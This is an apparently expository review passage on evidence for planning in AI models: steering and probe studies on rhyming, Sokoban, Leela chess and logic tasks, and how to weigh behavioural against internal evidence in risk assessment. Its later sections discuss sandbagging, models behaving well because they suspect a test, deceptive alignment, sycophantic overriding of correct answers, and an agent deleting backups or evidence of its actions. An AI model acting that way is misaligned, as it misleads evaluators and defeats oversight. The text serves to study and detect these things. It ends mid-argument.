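Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What's the Plan?* that planning is universal and occurs even in models with 1 billion parameters. They steered 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 10 rhyme families and directions averaged over 85 lines per family. Steering at the last word of the first line made most models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

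These results match Ma and Rui's for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, which is reassuring because the method is different and the sample is much larger. The two teams differ mainly over what to call planning. Maar and colleagues count the sound stored at the last word as already a representation of the coming rhyme, while Ma and Rui hold that a model that uses the last word while writing is responding to text already there. Ma and Rui's reading is safer for estimating how far ahead a model plans, since the sound of "fright" is a property of the first line whether or not the model has planned the second.

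Maar and colleagues also tested for backward planning. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the line. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model should write "trick" unusually often if it had written the line to end on that rhyme. All the models ended the line in the right rhyme family more often than chance. In a separate test with questions, steering a model from the answer "eye" to "heart" shifted the preceding article from "an" to "a".

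This appears to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found little backward planning in couplets. But a model could pass the restoration test by preparing only the last two or three words, since "in the" makes "night" likely even without the rest of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's test, on the other hand, could have missed some planning. They kept steering the model while it finished the line, and a strong push towards the new rhyme could have hidden a modest difference in how well the earlier words led up to it. Both results would make sense if most of these models prepare a short phrase and few prepare a whole line.

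### Planning and improvising in the same model

The horizon a model uses also depends on the task. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, which had improvised its rhyme for the carrot line, sometimes planned when it wrote code. They tested it on 60 short programming tasks it could solve. They counted the model as planning only if suppressing an early representation of a later token changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later token from the output. By this standard, the model planned on 13 tasks and improvised on 11. The other 36 received neither label.

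In one task, the model had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the code needs the number 1 near the end of the line, in "key=lambda x: x[1]". The model represented this "1" eleven tokens before writing it. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, never wrote the "1", and failed the task. The model planned further ahead in this task than Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the couplet.

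A plan can also be wrong. The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On a task about tetrahedral numbers, it represented both a "2" that belonged in the correct formula and a minus sign that led to an incorrect one. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the representation of the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

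Sometimes the suppression made the model's output incoherent. In one case the model just repeated the word "the", which technically met the criteria because the later token had disappeared. Nainani and colleagues put such cases in a separate "can't say" category. A study that only checked whether the later token disappeared would have counted them as planning.

### A network where the evidence agrees

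Probes, interventions and behaviour agree much better in a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network has about 1.3 million parameters and learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in simulator of what its moves would do.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the network would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Their readings, drawn on the grid, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate. During training, the network began to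 benefit from extra waiting time as the routes became readable, so the behavioural and probe results agree.

Bush and colleagues designed levels where the network could walk, or push a box, along either a short route or a long one. They added the probes' directions to the hidden states to mark the short route as unused and to start the network on the long route. Depending on the layer, the network then took the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels. Random directions of similar size led it to take the long route in about 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels.

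In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a probe to predict box movements up to 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. They also tested several other probes, and a high prediction score did not guarantee that intervening with a probe would strongly affect the network's actions. The prediction score in the table is F1, where 100 is perfect. The last column counts an intervention as successful if it works for any of the alternative directions, because the network tends not to follow directions that would leave a box stuck.

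| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the network uses the player's own route more than this table indicates. The study found the individual channels of the hidden state that store the routes. Changing the player-movement channels directly changed the action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The 53.2% figure is probably too low, because the test included moments when the player was pushing a box, and those channels matter only when it isn't. The weak result in 2024 came at least partly from an imprecise direction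 and from testing at moments when the information was not needed. A weak effect in a language model could have the same causes.

The 2025 study also erased what 59 of the route channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 channels that do not store routes cut it by 10.5%. The network evidently depends on a plan it keeps from one move to the next.

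The figure of 50 steps is still an encoded horizon, because no intervention altered only the fiftieth step to see whether the first move would change. The interventions changed the next move, or changed a route by acting again at every step. The researchers also disagree about how the network arrives at its plan. Bush and colleagues describe a search that evaluates and revises routes. The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares the values of complete plans, but it reports low confidence in this conclusion.

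The agreement is probably easier to find in this network than in a language model. Researchers know where to look for a plan about a particular square because each square has its own place in the hidden state, but a language model has no such fixed place for a rhyme.

### States that would not occur naturally

Every intervention puts the model in a state it did not reach by itself. After Ma and Rui's patch, the hidden state at the line break comes from a run about "fear" while the last word is still "fright", a combination no ordinary text would produce. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied features by as much as seven, which is probably further from normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common techniques often push hidden states outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also make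 the model produce the expected answer through a mechanism it never uses in normal runs.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could affect the answer when an intervention put the model into an unusual state. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen trained directions to switch the answer, and for most kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful switches relied mainly on the planted pathways. Two common measures of how unusual a changed state is were worse than chance at identifying these false successes.

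The problem seems much rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons leaving their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on this, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions the model most plausibly uses from their search. Their check can miss a pathway in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

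### Directions that work but are not used

A researcher who searches for a direction that changes the output may find one the model never uses. Suppose the hidden state at the line break contains two numbers. The first is 1 before an "-ight" rhyme and −1 before an "-ear" rhyme, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, but if it became positive, the model would write an "-ight" rhyme.

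Copying the whole state from an "-ight" run into an "-ear" run changes the state from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The second number is still 0, so the rhyme stays the same. Suppose the researcher instead patches only along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise together. The part of the difference (2, 0) that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), and the model writes an "-ight" rhyme. A probe could use the diagonal to distinguish the two kinds of run, and patching along it changes the output, but in normal runs the model chooses its rhyme in some other way.

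*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) demonstrated this kind of illusion in a real language model, where patching a direction activated a normally dormant pathway. Other researchers have disputed how often this happens in practice.

One safeguard is to compare the effect of a direction with the effect of copying the whole hidden state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of a state's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole state. In the example, the diagonal has an effect of +1 on the second number, the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −1, and the whole state has an effect of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposite effect. On a movie-review task, a direction they trained in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output three times as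 far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess came from a training method that kept rewarding larger effects.

Ma and Rui avoid this problem in their main results by copying whole hidden states. As a cross-check, they also steered Gemma-3-27B at the line break, which produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time, compared with a peak of 63% for patching. The steering used different prompts and 1.5 times the average difference between rhymes, so the higher figure is not evidence that the model relies on the line break more than patching suggests.

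### Effects that an intervention misses

An intervention can also make a representation look less important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but imperfect and noisy compensation for single attention heads in several models. If a model can compensate, an ablation will have a small effect even when the model normally relies on the ablated part.

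In a couplet, the last word of the first line is an obvious backup source for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that account for most of the effect of steering at the line break in the examples they analysed. Both heads read from the last word as well as the line break. Steering only at the line break therefore leaves the original rhyme available at the last word, which may be why it works slightly less well.

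The rhyme information that probes detect at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B could similarly be a spare copy. A researcher could test this by blocking attention from the second line to the last word of the first and checking whether the models still rhyme. If they did, the copy would be usable, though Ma and Rui's patches would still suggest that the models follow the last word when both are available.

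A plan may also be spread over several places. When Ma and Rui patched the attention heads in Gemma-3-27B one at a time, none had a measurable effect. Patching the top three together also did almost nothing, but patching the top five switched the rhyme 46% of the time. A researcher who stopped at three would have concluded that these heads were irrelevant. Similarly, Tanyel and Ayvaz note that replacing the hidden states at every text position in one layer has the full effect of changing the input, while replacing the state at a single position may not. In their movie-review example, the inputs differed in two words, and patching either one in an early layer moved the output only about half as far as patching the whole layer.

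### From a rhyme to an agent's task

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which output to look for: a rhyme, an article, a token in a program or the route of a box. No single word would reveal an agent's plan to move a database over several hours. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of broader actions instead, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion, but they note that little work has done this. The analysis is also slow. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the mechanisms its method found for a prompt of tens of words.

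These interventions have confirmed planning in language models over spans of two to about eleven tokens. Longer plans may exist in hidden states that nobody has tested in this way. If an agent keeps its plan in written notes, researchers can edit the notes, as with the note-follower at the fork, but this would miss any part the agent never wrote down.

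## When a plan is computed but not acted on

In the rhyming experiments, probes found information that most of the models did not seem to use. A model can also compute a plan, use it in part of its calculation, and still produce an output that contradicts it. This second case matters more for risk, because a behavioural test will then understate the model's foresight. The clearest example comes from chess.

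### Future moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The network's policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search program normally uses both to explore lines of play before it chooses a move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network alone, without the search. This network picks a move in one pass through its 15 layers and still reaches a Lichess rating of over 2600.

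The network is a transformer with a hidden state for each of the 64 squares of the chessboard instead of one for each token. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about a future move would be in the hidden state of the square where the piece lands. They tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third ply, so h4 is the square to examine for information about that move.

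For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as moving one piece, that strongly affected this network's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then patched hidden states from the altered board into the run on the original board. In layer 10, patching the third-ply square lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive unrelated square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

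Jenner and colleagues found an attention head, L12H12, that often carries information from the third-ply square back to the first-ply square. Setting that connection to zero had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the third-ply move with 92% accuracy. Decoding and intervention give consistent results here, so on many of these puzzles the network looks ahead at least three plies.

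*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh plies. Patching the fifth-ply square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, strongly in some and barely in others. The evidence for the seventh ply is weaker. Probe accuracy was low, though better than for a network with random parameters. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, corrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, as we would expect if it compares the two lines.

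The network often represents the best line even in puzzles it gets wrong. Jenner and colleagues had left those puzzles out because they saw no reason to expect this.

### Reading a move before the last layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a choice of move from every layer of the same network. To read layer 12, they ran the network normally up to that layer and zeroed everything the later layers would have added. They kept the steps that rescale the hidden states, so that the policy head received numbers in roughly their usual form. The result is the move the network would play if its later layers contributed nothing. Unlike a probe, this method has no parameters to train.

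These unfinished networks play recognisable chess, and they improve with depth. In a tournament between them, the version that stopped after layer 5 was rated 993 and the one that stopped after layer 13 was rated 1670. The complete network, which adds only layer 14, was rated 2268.

The complete network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. In some of the puzzles it failed, an earlier layer had ranked the right move first. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 solved puzzles for comparison. They also required the complete network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so it could finish the winning line if given the first move.

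In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and 76.9% of the right moves are checks. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases.

### A mate in two

In one forgotten puzzle, the player can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check (Qxf1+). The table shows the probability of this move and four others after selected layers.

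| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxf1+ (wins) | 46% | 60% | 88% | 31% | 6% |
| Qxh2+ | 24% | 23% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Qxg3+ | 15% | 6% | 2% | 11% | 0% |
| Qc8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 37% |
| Qd7 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 7% | 25% |

The complete network plays Qc8, a quiet queen move. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, rates the resulting position as lost by the equivalent of almost five pawns.

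The right move already leads at layer 0, but four queen captures share 98% of the probability there. The network seems to favour any capture by the queen, so the early lead is not a sign of planning. The change at layer 12 is more informative. The winning capture, Qxf1+, rises from 60% to 88%, while Qxh2+, a losing capture, falls from 23% to 3%. This layer contains head L12H12, which carries information back from the third ply. Cutting this head's connection between the two squares lowered the final probability of Qxf1+ from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was therefore still raising the probability of the winning move in the final output, but the last two layers had lowered it by much more.

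### How often a plan is dropped

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third-ply move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Patching the third-ply square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test this way.

This shows that look-ahead is present, but a bias toward checks and captures could still have produced the right move in the middle layers. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. They cut the connection in L12H12 and a similar one in another head. The right move then lost first place in 44.4% of the puzzles, compared with 7.5% when they cut other prominent connections in the same heads.

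That comes to about 900 puzzles, some of which would have changed anyway. This is a lower bound, since the information can also travel by other routes, but it is far below 8,648. The study establishes that the network sometimes computes a winning line and then does not play it, but it is less certain how many of the forgotten puzzles fit this description.

Another of the study's figures is less decisive than it sounds. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. But it rates each position in a separate run, with the move already made. Before any move, it gives an average win probability of only 21.6% and gives a draw the highest probability. After the right move, the win probability rises to 75.6%. In the mate-in-two position, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

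The 97.0% therefore shows that the network usually identifies the better position when it is on the board. Trying each move and comparing the results is already one ply of search, performed outside the network, so the figure doesn't show that the original pass contained the information that the move wins.

### A preference for safety

Sandmann and colleagues examined what the late layers were favouring, using measures from an old version of Stockfish with a hand-written evaluation. On 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The researchers then steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. They used the same direction for every position and had calculated it from ordinary games, not puzzles.

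This raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random directions helped far less, so a preference for safety is probably one cause of the forgetting.

The 71.7% may overstate how often the steering led the network to play a solution it had already found. In the general set, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which no layer had ever ranked the right move first. Based on the published figures, these must be roughly 240 of the 519 puzzles it newly solved. In some of them the right move may have been a close second. But puzzles tend to reward sacrifices and checks, so a network that plays more aggressively will solve more of them even if it finds nothing new. The steering also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it normally solves.

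The preference is sensible in ordinary play. The last layer drops many winning moves in puzzles, yet it raises the network's rating by almost 600 points. The training objective does not favour the wrong moves either. Leela's developers train the policy head to match the moves that the search program examines most. When Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. Positions like these probably never came up in training, so the network applied a preference that works well elsewhere.

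### Whether the network "can" find the move

Suppose a club player notices a queen sacrifice, distrusts it and plays a quiet move. Her coach tells her to play more boldly, and in the next such position she makes the sacrifice. We would say that she could already find these moves, because the coach's advice contained nothing about the position. If the coach had told her the move instead, playing it would not show that she could find it herself.

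A disposition is what a system does under ordinary conditions. A capacity is what it would do under a specified change that does not supply the answer. Whole-system performance is what the network does together with everything people attach to it, such as a search program. Leela's results on the forgotten puzzles differ greatly depending on which of the three is being described.

| What we are asking about | Test | Right move found |
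|---|---|---|
| The network's disposition | One ordinary pass | 0%, by definition |
| The network's capacity | One pass with steering away from safe play | 71.7% |
| The whole system's performance | The search program used in training | 99.4% |

The steering resembles the coach's general advice, since one fixed direction cannot contain the solutions to thousands of different positions. But it does supply the hint that bold moves are good here, which helps a lot in a set of puzzles. Anyone making a claim about capacity should therefore state which change produced the result and how much information that change supplied.

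The search program succeeds because it combines the two heads. At each position, it next explores the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, where value means the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. P(a) is the policy head's probability for a, N(a) is the number of visits to a, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c controls how much the search explores. A move with no visits gets a default Q.

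In the mate-in-two position, the policy head gives Qc8 a probability of 0.37 and Qxf1+ 0.058. Before either move has been visited, the second term is about six times larger for Qc8, so the search tries Qc8 earlier. But Qc8's value is −0.986. When the search reaches Qxf1+, the value head returns +0.998, which favours exploring that move further. With enough search, the engine solves forgotten puzzles, but more slowly with the last layer's policy than it would with layer 13's.

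Whether Leela can find the mate therefore depends on whether "Leela" means the network or the engine. An assessor who tested only the network would understate what the engine can do.

Sandmann and colleagues suspect that reasoning models may have no such safeguard. Developers train these models by sampling many chains of reasoning and rewarding those that reach the right answer. If a bias makes the right chain very rare, training will seldom reward it. This is a conjecture, but they cite evidence that late layers of language models can also override correct answers, for example to agree with the user.

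### Right inside, wrong outside

Some language models show a similar mismatch in their text when they write out deep lines of play but choose moves based on shallow ones. To look for such a mismatch in a model's hidden states, researchers often compare a probe's judgement of an answer with the model's own. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, as part of a study of eight kinds of planning question. These include which actions are possible now, what an action would change, whether some fact could ever become true, and what every successful plan must pass through.

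The study's main conclusion is that these questions draw on two abilities. One is reasoning about single actions and their immediate effects. The other is reasoning about everything that could be reached from the starting point. In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a right answer is the product of a chance for each ability:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the model has a 90% chance of success on the first ability and a 20% chance on the second, it answers correctly only 18% of the time, and raising the first chance to 100% would increase this only to 20%. Using larger models and written reasoning improved the ability to handle single actions but hardly changed the ability to reason about what is reachable.

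Huang and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states from Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time. In 32.0% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. Huang and colleagues call these cases "externalization failures", meaning that the model had the right judgement internally but did not express it.

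We can fill in the whole table from the published figures. The numbers in brackets are what we would expect if the probe and the model were right or wrong independently of each other.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% (33%) | 32% (33%) |
| Probe wrong | 16% (17%) | 18% (17%) |

Replacing the model's judgement with a coin toss would have given almost the same table, so the 32.0% doesn't measure how often the models conceal or fail to express something. The probe's accuracy is the interesting result, but it is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how accurate a predictor without access to the hidden states would have been.

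Further results from the study weaken the case for hidden ability. When Huang and colleagues asked yes-or-no versions of the three questions about reachability and necessary steps, and let the models reason in writing, the models answered correctly 63% to 78% of the time. The probe was less accurate on each kind of question, with scores from about 58% to 71%. The two sets of figures may not cover the same mix of models, but the models' best answers may well have been as accurate as the probe's.

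The researchers also gave the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 27 billion parameters, a full list of what was reachable. They had predicted that the list would mainly help with questions that both the probe and the model had got wrong, because the information seemed to be missing there. With the list, the model correctly answered 14.3% of those questions and 12.2% of the supposed externalization failures, a difference well within chance. Whether the probe had been right therefore did not predict which questions the model could answer with help.

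### A shifted threshold

A model's hidden states can distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones even when half of the model's answers are wrong. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, 1,200 logical conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time, so it was right 50% of the time. A probe on its hidden states separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with a score of 0.964, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

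Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was visible in the model's output probabilities. Before a model answers, it gives "yes" and "no" a score each. The margin is the "yes" score minus the "no" score, and the model answers yes if the margin is above zero. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 5, 6 and 7, and three invalid ones have margins of 2, 3 and 4. The model answers yes to all six, even though every valid conclusion has a higher margin than every invalid one. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 4.5 makes all six answers correct.

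The margins of Qwen3-0.6B followed this pattern less neatly. They ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, but all were above zero. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cut-off on some logical structures and tested it on others, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked just as well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt, which requires access only to the model's text, had nearly the same effect, mainly because the examples shifted the margins until about half were below zero.

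To see how general this was, the researchers varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the margins moved away from a balanced cut-off, with a Spearman correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The ranking of the conclusions by margin changed much less.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for answers that are no better than chance:

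- If the margin ranks answers well, the threshold is in the wrong place, and one number can repair it.
- If a probe ranks answers well but the margin does not, the model has computed something that its output fails to use.
- If neither works, there is nothing for these methods to recover.

An example of the last case is a maze task in which the model had to say where an ant ended up after a series of moves. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. With two or three, they scored 0.59 and 0.70, so the hidden states contained information that the output did not use. In the logic task, the probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for Qwen3-0.6B and only 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Even so, on 82 questions that a 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, the probe was right 63.4% of the time.

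A shifted threshold might also explain part of the gap that Huang and colleagues found. Their models' average accuracy was 50%, which is what answering yes to every question would give on a balanced set. This is a guess, because the study does not report the margins. Researchers should still check the output probabilities before concluding that an ability is hidden inside a model, because someone without access to the model's internals may be able to recover most of it from those probabilities.

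The two language-model studies are also about correct judgement rather than planning distance. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises has nothing to do with how far ahead a model plans. Even when a model correctly judges that a state is reachable, we can't tell how many steps it considered, if any. Leela is the only one of these cases where we can say how far ahead the unused computation reached.

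### When the probe supplies the knowledge

A trained probe learns from correct answers that the model never had. Suppose a network that plays Sokoban represents where the boxes and walls are but has never learned that a box in a corner is stuck. A researcher trains a probe on thousands of positions labelled "solvable" or "unsolvable". The probe learns from the labels that a box in a corner usually means "unsolvable", and it scores well by applying that rule to the box positions the network represents.

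Similar shortcuts exist in text. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.817, because many of the invalid ones sounded less plausible. On pairs that used the same words in different roles, the probe scored only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Only those pairs give clear evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with its premises.

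The problem was worse when models wrote their own conclusions. In those cases, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. These models often gave incomplete answers, which a reader could see without a probe.

This is one reason why the chess evidence is stronger. The early readings of Leela's choices use the network's own policy head, with no added training. The margin between "yes" and "no" has the same advantage, because fitting one cut-off gives the model very little information, while training a probe with a separate weight for every number in a hidden state can give it a great deal. Further training of the model itself can also supply new knowledge, so success after such training must be interpreted just as carefully.

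### Deliberate underperformance

None of the causes described so far involve deliberate underperformance, which researchers often call sandbagging. A sandbagging model would also compute the right answer internally and give a wrong one. The difference is that it would have to represent something about its situation, for example that a high score would lead its developers to restrict it, and that representation would have to make its answer worse.

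Leela's policy network cannot behave differently because it is being tested. Its input is the current position, the seven before it and a few facts such as castling rights, none of which distinguish a test from a game. Qwen3-0.6B's constant yes answers also do not seem deliberate. The model's margins were already shifted before its instruction training, so the shift did not begin when developers taught it to please its users.

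A model that reliably scores well below chance must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it isn't necessarily failing on purpose. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the margins of the 4-billion-parameter model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one arrangement, with a score of 0.03. The model had apparently attached the wrong meanings to the letters.

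A successful repair doesn't rule out the possibility that the model answered wrongly on purpose, either. If a model deliberately answered yes to everything, its margins might still rank the conclusions correctly, and a new cut-off would then restore its accuracy, as it did for Qwen3-0.6B.

A more useful test would keep the questions the same and change what depends on the score. A researcher could tell the model in some runs that the test is practice and in others that a high score will delay its release. If accuracy falls only in the second set of runs, innocent explanations become less likely. The researcher would need several wordings of each message, because wording alone can shift the threshold. If the researcher could find the model's representation of the delay, intervening on it would give stronger evidence.

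A positive result would also change the estimate of how far ahead the model plans. The model's answer would depend on something it expected to happen after the test, perhaps weeks later, even if the question required no lookahead.

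## Which evidence should govern a risk assessment

An assessor deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised for a week may have a behavioural estimate of how far ahead it plans in hours, an internal estimate in tokens, and reasons to doubt both. Some people think behaviour should settle the matter, because agents cause harm through their actions. Others think nobody can verify certain safety claims without looking inside the model. A third group thinks the right evidence depends on the claim.

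### Behaviour should govern

The case for relying on behaviour has three premises:

1. Agents cause harm through their actions.
2. An agent that has completed a task is able to complete it.
3. Nobody has shown that an internal measurement predicts success on tasks that take hours or days.

If all three are true, the assessor should base safeguards on what the agent has done in tests, and should not loosen them because a study finds only a six-token plan.

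Harm comes through actions. If an agent deletes a company's backups, the company loses the same data whether the agent planned the deletion for hours or did it out of habit. But the assessor has to decide before the week begins, and two agents with identical test records can behave differently once conditions change. At the fork, the simulator and the habit agent both turned right until the researcher changed the rewards. A deployment can change the rewards too, for example by giving the agent access to a payment system that was not in the tests. People who favour behavioural evidence can reply that the assessor should test more conditions, which requires no access to hidden states, but this helps only with the conditions the assessor thinks of.

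Even critics of behavioural testing accept that completing a task proves that a model can do it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists the evidence needed for several kinds of claim. It rates behavioural evidence as sufficient, and internal evidence as unnecessary, for the claim that a model has a capability. The assessor still has to check that the model didn't cheat or memorise the answers.

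The usual objection is that this premise doesn't cover failure. Suppose an agent fails a task in 300 independent attempts. If its true chance of success were 1%, the probability of 300 failures would be only about 5%, so the assessor can be fairly confident that the chance is below 1%. But that applies only under the test conditions. The same model might often succeed with better tools or some extra training, just as Leela's policy network solved most of its forgotten puzzles once researchers steered it away from safe play. Developers can put more effort into elicitation, and the assessor can add a margin by treating a 16-hour agent as if it could do 32-hour tasks. These steps may not be enough if the model fails on purpose.

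The premise about internal measurements is correct so far. Researchers have used interventions to confirm plans in language models over two to about eleven tokens, and none of those studies compared the result with performance on a long task. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues more broadly that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do it better without. The post applies this especially to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only because doing so helps it get through training or testing. In a comment on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one researcher was somewhat sceptical that non-behavioural evidence could convince other people that a model is deceptive. A company will probably find it easier to act on a log of an agent deleting evidence of its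 actions than on a high probe score.

Even if an internal measurement doesn't predict how long a task an agent can finish, it can show whether a test measured what it was meant to measure.

### A test that stopped working

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the hidden states that seemed to carry this suspicion. They found some by comparing a sentence that called the scenario fictional with one that called it real. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. It took the misaligned action in 0% to 5% of scenarios under most settings, and in up to 8% or 9% with some of the directions. Steering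 with random directions had neither effect.

Researchers disagree about why the original rate was zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) says that the model recognised the tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers think that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. They also note that the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which took the misaligned action about 11% of the time. On either explanation, the zero rate was poor evidence about how the model would act when it did not suspect a test.

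People who favour behavioural evidence can fairly point out that the 8% is also a behavioural result, since the researchers changed the hidden states and then counted actions. The internal work fixed a flaw in the behavioural test but did not replace it, and the fix was imperfect because steering puts the model in a state it might not reach by itself.

### Some claims need internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot support some of the claims that regulators now care about, however well people run them. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

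1. Some important safety claims assert that something is absent.
2. A model that hides a property during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
3. Internal evidence might tell the two apart.

Their examples include the absence of hidden objectives and of strategic deception. For the week-long deployment, the claim might be that the agent has no aim beyond its assigned work. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence does not support the claim.

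One reply is that good behavioural tests can give probabilistic bounds, which regulators already accept for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this works for narrower claims, such as limits on demographic bias. They think it works for aircraft partly because engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail and physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet. Frontier AI has no comparable limits yet.

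The second premise is easiest to examine with Bayes' rule:

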